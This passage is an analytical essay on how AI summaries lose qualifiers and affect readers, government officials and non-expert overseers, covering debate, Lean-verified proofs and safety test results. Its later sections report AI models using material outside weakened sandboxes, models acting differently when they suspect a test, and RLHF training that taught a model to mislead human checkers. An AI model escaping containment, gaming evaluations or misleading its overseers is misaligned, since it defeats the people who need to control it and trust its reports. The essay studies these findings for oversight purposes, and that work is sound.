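At the end of the survey, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment called XYZ. Of those who made a choice, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense, and only 6% chose the bare generic. Several people disliked "might" because they found it uninformative. One wrote that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of its 50 runs, and its output included the argument that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose "study suggests" in 28 runs and the past tense in 20.

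People preferred the wording "the study suggests", yet they found hedged conclusions less credible. The researchers' explanation is that the hedged group also included the unpopular "might". But four of the six hedged conclusions in each survey used "the study suggests", so "might" would have to account for most of the drop in credibility. People may instead think that a good report of a single study should sound less credible than a settled fact.

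### What a model's rating can show

Both models consistently rated generics as broad and credible claims. These ratings show how a model responds to a kind of sentence, but they aren't evidence that it believes the claim. The 50 runs of each model also come from one system, so close agreement among them shows that the system is consistent, not that 50 independent readers reached the same view.

The ratings may help explain why models so often put results in the present tense. The coefficients imply that changing a generic to the past tense made almost no difference to how broadly either model rated it, although hedges lowered their ratings about as much as they lowered laypeople's. A model that treats "reduced" and "reduces" as equally broad might swap one for the other. But the study didn't test summaries, so it can't establish that the same pattern affects them.

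The ratings also do not show that the models are wrong. They can only show disagreement, because the survey had no independent measure of how widely each finding holds. A high rating may be justified for the conclusion that statins reduce cardiovascular events, which many trials support, but perhaps less so for the conclusion that musicians and actors "hold stronger growth mindsets". A reader who checks a broad summary by asking ChatGPT-5 how widely the finding applies could still be misled, because the answer may be even broader than the reader's own guess.

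### Easy text and confident readers

Readers of a difficult text can at least tell that they might not understand it. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) investigated whether the way a text presents science affects how much laypeople rely on their own judgement of the science. The result, which psychologists call the easiness effect, is that people who read a simplified account tend to agree with it more and feel better able to judge it.

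In an experiment reported in *When science becomes too easy*, people read either popular articles or digests written for experts. They agreed more with claims supported by the popular articles. According to The Psychologist, they were also more confident that they understood the issue and less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Scharrer's team thinks jargon and detail remind readers how complicated a subject is.

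When GPT-4 simplified the medical abstracts that Trienes and colleagues studied, it lost more information from the methods than from any other part. Methods are hard to read, so a text without them is easier. That could make readers more confident in their own judgement of the result, even though they have lost information they need to judge it.

Scharrer and colleagues (2021) found that easy texts increased people's reliance on their own judgement only when the claim agreed with what they already believed. If an easy summary says that a product works, a manager who hopes it does would therefore be more at risk of relying too much on their own judgement than a colleague who doubts it.

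A team at the University of Cologne found that people understood scientific studies better from simpler video summaries. Viewers also considered the simpler videos more credible and felt more able to evaluate the studies themselves. First watching a video designed to counter this bias did not change their judgments.

It is less clear whether easy text also makes people trust its authors more. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues note in *Ideally Easy and Scientific* that most research had tested ease and a scientific writing style separately. When researchers varied both in summaries read by 1,467 laypeople, a more scientific style increased trust but ease did not. This is compatible with Scharrer's results, because trusting an author is different from feeling able to judge a claim without an expert.

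These experiments all used popular science or research summaries, and none compared AI summaries with their source papers. If ease causes the effect, fluent AI summaries should have a similar one. But a chatbot also answers follow-up questions, which could expose a gap or make the reader even more confident.

### References, confidence marks and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested what makes people trust the AI summaries that many now see at the top of search results. The 4,927 participants, who were representative of US adults, saw answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. All the answers came from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw them presented as ordinary search results. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

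People trusted the same information slightly less when they thought AI had written it. Adding references raised their trust, and broken or invented references raised it as much as valid ones, even though participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

The effect of references was significant for only three of the nine questions: those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs. It was not significant for healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Splitting the answers by topic makes real effects harder to detect, but the overall result may still exaggerate how much references matter for medical or scientific questions.

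Even a valid reference helps readers notice an omission only if they open it and find what was left out. In Li and Aral's study, participants who trusted AI answers more clicked on them more often but spent less time evaluating them. These results suggest that the people most inclined to trust an answer may be the least likely to check its references carefully.

Another design used colour to show how confident the AI system was in each part of an answer, and this reduced trust. Participants saw low-confidence marks either alone or mixed with high-confidence marks, but never high-confidence marks alone, so the experiment doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that trust fell "whether that confidence is high or low". Trust fell less with the mixture, so the high-confidence marks may even have raised it. This design also can't mark a missing caveat, because it can colour only words that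 are in the answer.

These ratings measured stated trust, which people don't always act on. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment that measured something closer to a decision. People said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading original reviews, and in 84% after reading AI summaries of positive reviews. The researchers concluded that subtle changes in framing can alter what people choose. However, saying you would buy headphones is very different from deciding on a treatment, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone or a missing caveat.

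### Remembering the summary instead of the event

Readers who have seen the original evidence should be better protected. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* by showing participants a 25-second animation in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. Some participants saw a stop sign at the junction, and others saw a yield sign.

Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Those who read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. They still remembered some of the video, since 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory*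 (2026), it made no difference whether the researchers said that an AI or a person had written the summary.

The gap between the two groups may arise partly because the accurate summary helped people who had forgotten the sign, so it doesn't show that the misleading summary damaged 38.8% of memories. Suppose a share f of people gave whatever answer the summary gave, and the rest relied on memory and were right with probability c. The accurate group would then score f + (1 − f)c and the misled group (1 − f)c. The difference between the scores is f, so f is 38.8%, and the scores then give a c of about 73%. On these assumptions, nearly two in five people followed the summary, but some of them may have had no clear memory of the sign before they read it.

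The wrong sign was also a false detail rather than an omission, and the researchers introduced it by editing AI summaries to swap the signs (SmarterArticles, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*, 2026). In a separate part of the study, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The experiment did not test how such an omission affects a viewer's memory. Viewers would probably notice that the collision was missing, but a reader who never saw the video couldn't.

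The result therefore applies to technical findings mainly when someone has already read the study. A committee member might read a paper, then read an AI summary of it, and later remember the summary's incorrect dose instead of the paper's. An expert in the field might be harder to mislead, because they have more reason to notice a dose than a viewer has to notice a road sign. Most people who rely on summaries have never read the study, so they have no memory of it to distort, but they also can't catch the error.

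An earlier experiment used material closer to a technical report. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how people read articles, including one on drug development, and then received an AI summary or discussed the article with a chatbot. Chatbots that inserted small falsehoods increased false memories and reduced correct ones. MIT Media Lab, where the researchers work, reports that misleading conversations produced more false memories than misleading text.

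Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, adds in Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* that people given misleading summaries or chats were less confident even about the true information they remembered. The falsehoods were again deliberate, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary summaries reduce readers' confidence. But a reader who is less sure what the article said is less likely to object when a summary misstates it.

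## What changes when policymakers get expert evidence through AI?

Ministers and legislators seldom read technical studies. They usually see a short brief from an adviser, who may have read only a summary of the studies. Language models now write or shorten some of these briefs. A mistake in a brief can affect everyone covered by a decision based on it, and most of those people will never see the brief.

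### How governments and legislatures use AI

Every official in Britain's House of Commons has Microsoft's chatbot Copilot Chat. Officials often use it to summarise information, but the House keeps no records of how they use it, according to the MP Nick Smith in *House of Commons* (2025), a written answer for the commission that runs the House. Government departments can also use AI to draft submissions, the papers that advise a minister on a decision. A hub launched in May 2025 offers officials guidance on prompts for this and instructions to check the drafts for accuracy, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers*. The government collects no data on how many answers to parliamentary questions officials research or draft with AI, Baroness Smith told the House of Lords in *Written Questions* (2026).

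Both chambers of the US Congress have approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also approved Claude. Washington Post reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. House guidance bars staff from using a chatbot to finalise legislation, but most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules. McDaniel reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) that Senate offices are not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety.

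Preliminary survey data in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* show that 88% of parliaments use AI. That figure covers any use, so the share that rely on it to summarise evidence could be much lower.

### What the official trials tested

In early 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, in which Llama 2 70B summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Five ASIC staff scored its summaries alongside human ones, without knowing that a model had written any of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the model's 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors complained the model missed key points. ASIC's chair told senators that its output was bland but "wasn't misleading", although Amazon's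 draft report acknowledged that some summaries contained misleading information. The model is now several generations old, and the testers spent only a week improving it and its prompts, so the trial is mainly of historical interest.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which gives the US Congress nonpartisan analysis, ran a much larger test, in which six models summarised about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the summaries met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026). Legis1 puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 would have passed. A summary could fail on any of the four criteria, so the figure doesn't show how many got the bill wrong. Some of the models may have been two years old when Donfried testified. CRS plans to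 compare ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two other tools in the 2027 fiscal year, but many congressional offices already use them.

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which two junior researchers each reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two search tools. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the other took 117.75, although the AI-assisted draft needed more revision. Only four of the 38 studies cited appeared in both reviews.

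Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality, partly because each gave six explanations of how technology affects growth, and four of the six had the same themes in both reviews. But reviews with the same themes can support different policies. Under "cost barriers", the explanation in the human review was that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the one in the AI-assisted review was that new technology can lower fixed costs, particularly for smaller firms. A minister who read only the human review might want to subsidise small firms, while one who read only the AI-assisted review might see less need to. Only one researcher worked on each review, so nobody can tell whether AI caused the difference.

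### Sorting public responses by theme

Matching by theme is also how the UK government has tested Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to a consultation. Consult proposes a list of themes for officials to edit, then labels each response with the themes it contains. Evaluators compare its labels with a human reviewer's by calculating an F1 score for each response:

F1 = 2m / (2m + a + b),

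where m is the number of labels that Consult and the reviewer both chose, a the number only Consult chose, and b the number only the reviewer chose. If Consult chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested the AI tool Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). Another *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, covers a much larger consultation on disability benefits, with 87,738 responses reviewed. In about two hours, Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Officials credit the tool with speeding up the decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat (UK government, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*).

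| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the benefits trial, Consult seemed to agree with reviewers more than they agreed with each other, but the design favoured the tool because reviewers saw Consult's labels and could change them. On average, a reviewer kept Consult's labels for 73% of responses. If two reviewers decided independently, both would keep the labels for the same response only about 53% of the time, and otherwise they would agree only if they made the same change. A fairer test would have reviewers label responses without seeing Consult's labels.

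When reviewers changed the labels, they added 19,047 and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. In the Scottish trial, reviewers gave 793 responses the label "Other", which marks a point missing from the list of themes, whereas Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", Consult had chosen "No Reason Given", so it may have treated an unusual reason as no reason. Some of these additions were reviewers' mistakes or a way to record a negative opinion. But the reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, so Consult had dropped them when it condensed the list.

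These trials did not test whether AI preserves qualifiers. A person who supports licensing beauty clinics only if the licence is cheap could correctly be labelled "supports licensing", but the count would omit the condition. Officials can still read the original response, and the differences between Consult and the reviewers barely changed which themes ranked highest. That is reassuring for a tool meant to give, in the words of DSIT's *Consult*, "an initial indication of the themes", but it is little evidence of how well AI summarises research.

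### Invented references and lost meaning

The best-known failures of AI in official documents involve invented references rather than altered findings. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government after readers found references to nonexistent papers in a report it had written partly with AI. Anyone can catch such an error by searching for the reference, but that search won't show whether a summary has dropped a qualifier from a real paper's findings.

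Journalists and opponents are likely to find many more invented references than lost qualifiers, regardless of which is more common. In summer 2026, a staff member for Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's summary of an amendment into the public record with the words "Claude responded" still in it. The mistake spread on social media because it was obvious. A summary that left out an exception in the amendment would have looked normal.

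The official trials contain a few documented errors of meaning. Egan and colleagues describe how Claude 2 first reported that a study did not cover the UK, when a footnote in the paper stated that it did. The researcher checked the paper and corrected the error, which might otherwise have led a British ministry to ignore relevant evidence. Nobody appears to have traced a government decision to a qualifier that an AI summary dropped. Such a case would be hard to find, because governments keep few records of when officials use AI.

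### When a missing qualifier changes the decision

Without such a case, the concern rests on an argument. Some policy choices depend on a qualifier, but models remove qualifiers more often than they add them, and officials often can't detect this. Because many officials use the same few models, they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

An invented example shows how a policy choice can turn on a qualifier. A ministry will offer a training programme to all unemployed people only if it has at least a 0.6 chance of working for the average person eligible. The chance is 0.8 for people like those in the study, who were all under 25, but they make up only a quarter of those eligible. For everyone else, the chance is 0.4. The average is

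0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5,

so the ministry should not offer the programme to everyone. But if the brief says only that the programme works for unemployed people 80% of the time, an official will compare 0.8 with 0.6 and approve it. For every 1,000 people who take part, the official will expect 800 to benefit, when the true expectation is 500.

The study couldn't have supplied the figure of 0.4, because it included nobody over 25. If the official had seen the words "under 25", they would have known to ask an expert about older people. They might also have seen that it would be better to offer the programme only to people under 25, for whom it easily passes the threshold.

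The missing qualifier changes the decision only because the threshold lies between 0.5, the true average, and 0.8, the figure in the brief. With a threshold of 0.45 or 0.85, the official would make the same choice either way. The right decision also depends on the share of eligible people who are under 25, like those in the study. If that share is s, the average chance is 0.4 + 0.4s. This reaches the threshold of 0.6 when s is one half, so approving the programme would have been right if at least half of those eligible were under 25.

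Some decisions must depend on a qualifier in this way, but nobody has counted how many. Many others depend mainly on cost, law or politics, and a better brief would not change them.

### Which way models err, and whether officials notice

Most tests so far suggest that models remove qualifiers more often than they add them, but some recent GPT models lean towards caution on some tasks. A department that switches models could therefore replace one bias with another. Too much caution can also lead to a bad decision. For example, if a brief on the training programme stressed only that the results might not apply more widely, an official might reject the programme even for the under-25s. None of these tests used briefs written for policymakers, so we don't know how often either error reaches a minister.

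Whether officials can detect a missing qualifier depends on what they can compare the text with. Consult's reviewers saw each response beside its labels, and most responses were short. In the benefits trial, the median review took 19 seconds, and reviewers still found thousands of missing themes. They had also been asked to look for missing themes. An official checking a technical submission may have neither a short source to compare it with nor instructions to look for gaps.

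Users can know that a model makes mistakes without being able to find them. Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post that he asks ChatGPT about public health insurance while driving, and compared it to talking to an expert. "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct," he added. He can't check a source while driving, and knowing that any answer might be wrong doesn't help him work out which ones to doubt.

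### Why a hundred briefs can repeat one mistake

There is strong evidence that many officials in Congress and the House of Commons use the same few models. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 Copilot licences, about half of which are in use. Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party or politician, so one company's design choice affects every office that uses it. If a model tended to drop qualifiers, that could affect just as many offices, and no refusal message would alert users to it.

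People often hope that errors will cancel out when many people look at the same question. That works if the errors are independent. Suppose that n officials each get a brief, that the error in each has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The formula follows from adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², then dividing by n². The table shows how much of a single brief's variance remains in the average.

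| Number of briefs | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 50.05% |

If the errors in any two briefs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 briefs removes only about half of the variance, which is about what averaging two independent briefs would remove. Another 900 would make almost no difference, because the variance of the average can't fall below the correlation times the variance of a single brief.

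A shared bias is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it. If every brief on the training programme leaves out "under 25" and implies a chance of 0.8, the average of 100 briefs is also 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. The officials might even become more confident when they see that they agree.

Nobody appears to have measured the correlation (r) between errors in different briefs written with AI. Officials ask different questions and supply different documents, which should lower it. But two officials who ask the same model about the same abstract will probably get very similar answers. Using models from different companies would lower it only if the models made different errors.

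Having many readers can help if one of them checks the source. Suppose each of 20 committee members has an independent 5% chance of opening the study. The chance that at least one opens it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single correction could have more influence than a hundred briefs that repeat the error, but whoever opens the study would first have to notice the missing qualifier and tell the others.

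### Questions, advisers and offices with no staff

Unlike a printed brief, an AI system can answer as many questions as an official wants to ask. The researcher who used AI in the British trial asked it to break unfamiliar methods into simple steps and then asked follow-up questions. An official could ask who took part in the training study and learn within seconds that everyone was under 25. This works only if the official thinks to ask and the model has access to that part of the paper.

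Governments also employ people who can judge the evidence. Donfried, quoted in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, advised members of Congress to "go to CRS first" because she was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis. CRS has about 400 analysts and attorneys, many of whom would catch an error that a legislator would miss. But they can correct a brief only if someone shows it to them, and an adviser who uses AI to summarise research outside their field may be no better than the official at spotting errors.

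Human advisers also make mistakes, and the human summaries in the Australian trial lost almost a fifth of the available points. A department that compares AI briefs with human ones should consider both the size of the errors and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose AI briefs have half the error variance of human ones, but the correlation between errors is 0.5 for AI and 0.1 for people. The average of 100 AI briefs would then have about 25% of the error variance of one human brief, compared with 11% for the average of 100 human briefs. The AI system would be better for an official who reads one brief, but worse for a group that pools judgements based on many briefs. Human errors can also coincide, for example when every adviser has read the same press release.

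The best argument for using AI is that many offices have no expert to ask. State senators in South Dakota have no full-time staff, and one of them, Amber Hulse, told The Washington Post that she uses AI to research policy and write legislation. In Congress, Representative Keith Self's office built a tool that summarises bills and drafts an assessment of their regulatory impact for less than a dollar a run, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

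A flawed brief can be worse than none. In the training example, an office that had no evidence and rejected the programme by default would have made a better decision than one that relied on the AI summary. Over many decisions, though, an office with usable summaries of most proposals will probably do better than one that has to guess. CRS has a backlog of bills to summarise, most of which never reach a vote by the full chamber. Until it catches up, a member who wants to understand one of those bills may have to choose between an AI summary and the legal text.

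## Can a non-expert oversee technical work through AI explanations?

A member of Congress who reads an AI summary of a bill could, given enough time, read the bill instead, but an official who has to approve an encryption standard or decide whether a company may release an AI model often has to judge work that only specialists can follow. AI systems now also produce some work that even specialists struggle to follow. The official can ask a language model to explain the work, but should rely on the explanation only if the work is right, the explanation is faithful to it, and the official understands the explanation.

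Any of these three conditions can fail while the others hold. A model can faithfully explain a proof that contains a mistake, or describe a sound safety test so loosely that the official draws the wrong conclusion from it. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three hold only about 73% of the time.

### Letting two AI systems argue

An overseer who can't check an answer might still be able to judge an argument about it. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debaters who had read a long story argued over a question about it. The judges had not read the story but could see quotations that a program had checked against it. People chose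 the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with weaker models as the judges. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. It was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results on mathematics, coding and logic were mixed. Overseers are often in a similar position to the judges on those tasks, because they have the whole document but lack the skill to follow it.

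*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 that people already had opinions on. Judges who heard an AI debate were about 10% more accurate than those who heard from one AI adviser. People with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did, so debate may help least when an overseer is already convinced of something false.

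An AI explanation that no one argues against can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model more convincing but no better at its tasks. After this training, people with a few minutes to check the model's work approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% for questions about stories and 18.3% for programming problems.

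In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. The difference is probably that each debater had an opponent, so judges who heard a persuasive case for a wrong answer also heard a persuasive reply. This is a reason to prefer a debate to a single explanation, although the models in these experiments are much less capable than current ones.

Even 88% accuracy may be less useful to an overseer than it sounds. Suppose that one project in ten is unsafe and that an official judges safe and unsafe projects correctly 88% of the time. Of the projects the official approves, the unsafe share is

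0.1 × 0.12 / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.88) ≈ 1.5%,

which is a large improvement on the original 10%. But about 55% of the projects the official stops would have been safe. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a stopped project costs compared with an unsafe one. Choosing the right side in a debate also doesn't show that the judge could say what the answer covers, and a regulator who has to write conditions into a licence would need to know that.

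### When a computer has checked the proof

Mathematics comes closest to settling whether work is right without an expert's opinion. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that Lean is a language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Alpöge published in November 2026 was in Lean, so people could begin checking it by running a program.

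The kernel can have bugs too. AI systems found several during 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one to pass off a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI do this unless someone had asked it to. Lean's developers have since reduced the risk. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that a single command now rechecks a proof with several independent kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. A bug in the compiler that turns it into a running program could still affect it, so there is also a version in another programming language, Rust, which is very unlikely to share the same bug.

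For a non-expert, the weaker link is the statement. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement has the same meaning as the theorem in English. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with two lines of code that define the following statement:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

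A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in the natural numbers for n > 2 resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, so the mistake would come to light only when somebody tried to prove it and couldn't.

A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse for an overseer, because the statement can then be proved. Suppose someone fixes the first error by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but types aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ aⁿ instead of aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is obviously true because bⁿ is positive. Lean would certify a short proof of it, and the file could still be called "Fermat's Last Theorem".

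Anyone who knows Lean would spot either slip in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions, and it treats the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense for a theorem mathematicians already accept, because a wrong definition would probably make the list incomplete and the statement impossible to prove. A proof is much weaker evidence that a new result has been stated correctly, because nobody knows beforehand whether the intended statement is true.

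Sometimes the code leaves out the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main result in its code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive result that falls short of the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but an official who read that the paper "comes with a machine-checked proof" would very likely assume that its main theorem had been checked.

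The official could ask a model to translate the Lean statement back into English. That translation could also be unfaithful, although the text it explains is much shorter. A model might well describe the faulty Fermat statement as covering positive whole numbers, because the theorem is usually stated that way. GPT-5.2 made a comparable mistake when it supplied a phrase missing from the definition of standby redundancy and then accepted the definition.

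Running the check is also hard when the code is very long. Anthropic's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and when a mathematician the company had asked to look at it tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A regulator without such a machine would have to trust someone else's report that the code compiles.

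A proof can pass every check without anyone understanding it. OpenAI has shown that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that the version of the proof checked by computer in Lean leaves little doubt that the result is correct, "even though the natural-language proof is mostly incomprehensible". They also note that the written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways in many of OpenAI's later papers.

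A proof that nobody understands is enough for some decisions but not others. Someone awarding a prize for the theorem may need to know only that it is true. An engineer who wants to know whether the blow-up could occur in a simulation of a real fluid has to understand which starting conditions produce it and why. The engineer can't learn that from a certificate, and an AI explanation of an incomprehensible proof would be hard for anyone to check.

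### The 3.1% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

Most safety decisions have no equivalent of Lean, so an overseer has to rely on test results, whose qualifiers are easy to lose. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested how it behaved in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

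Suppose a regulator has to decide whether companies may run the model on sensitive systems, and an AI summary leaves out one part of this finding.

| Missing or changed | What the regulator might wrongly infer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Used outside material" becomes "got out" | The model stayed inside the sandbox 97% of the time | Too reassuring |
| The sandboxes were weakened | The model broke through sound security in 3% of cases | Too alarming |
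| These were test scenarios | About 3 in 100 ordinary jobs end this way | Too alarming |
| The figure for Mythos 5 was 39% | The problem is new or getting worse | Too alarming |
| The model often suspects a test | It would behave the same way in real work | Probably too reassuring |

The difference between getting out and using what is outside is clearest in a second Anthropic test, Siren, which puts something helpful, such as a file or a password, just outside a weakened sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic separately counted how often models reached outside, used what was there, and used it without reasonable justification. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models,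 unjustified use occurred in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. A summary could accurately describe these models either as crossing the boundary in up to 32% of scenarios or as misbehaving in under 2%.

Omitting "weakened" could also mislead the regulator in the other direction. A test in a weakened sandbox measures whether a model will escape when escape is easy, and gives little idea of whether it could escape a sound one. A regulator who thought the sandboxes were sound might conclude from the 3.1% figure that the model usually lacks the skill to escape. The low figure could equally come from a capable model that usually stays within its limits. Such a model could become dangerous if new instructions changed that behaviour.

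Instructions make a large difference. According to Faisal, naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundaries made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox in Siren. Removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. No single percentage therefore describes a model's behaviour under every set of instructions. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and 杨 relays Anthropic's warning that the test rates are not probabilities of real-world harm.

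Headlines have room for few of these details. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, adds "in controlled testing" below the headline, but doesn't mention in either place that the sandboxes were weak. Someone who read only the headline might think the model had been escaping from secure systems and now did so less often.

### A model that suspects a test

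The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines what Anthropic published about Mythos 5.2's ability to recognise tests. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit. They judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

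A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let t be the share of sandbox scenarios in which the model suspected a test, u the rate at which it used outside material in those scenarios, and v the rate in the rest. Then

t × u + (1 − t) × v = 3.1%.

If the model never used outside material when it suspected a test, u is zero and v, the rate at which it used such material when it didn't suspect one, is 3.1% / (1 − t), where t is how often it suspected a test. That would make v about 5.4% if t were 43%, and 31% if t were 90%. The 43% comes from the audit, not the sandbox test, so it can't simply be used as t. The scenarios that look most like tests may also differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

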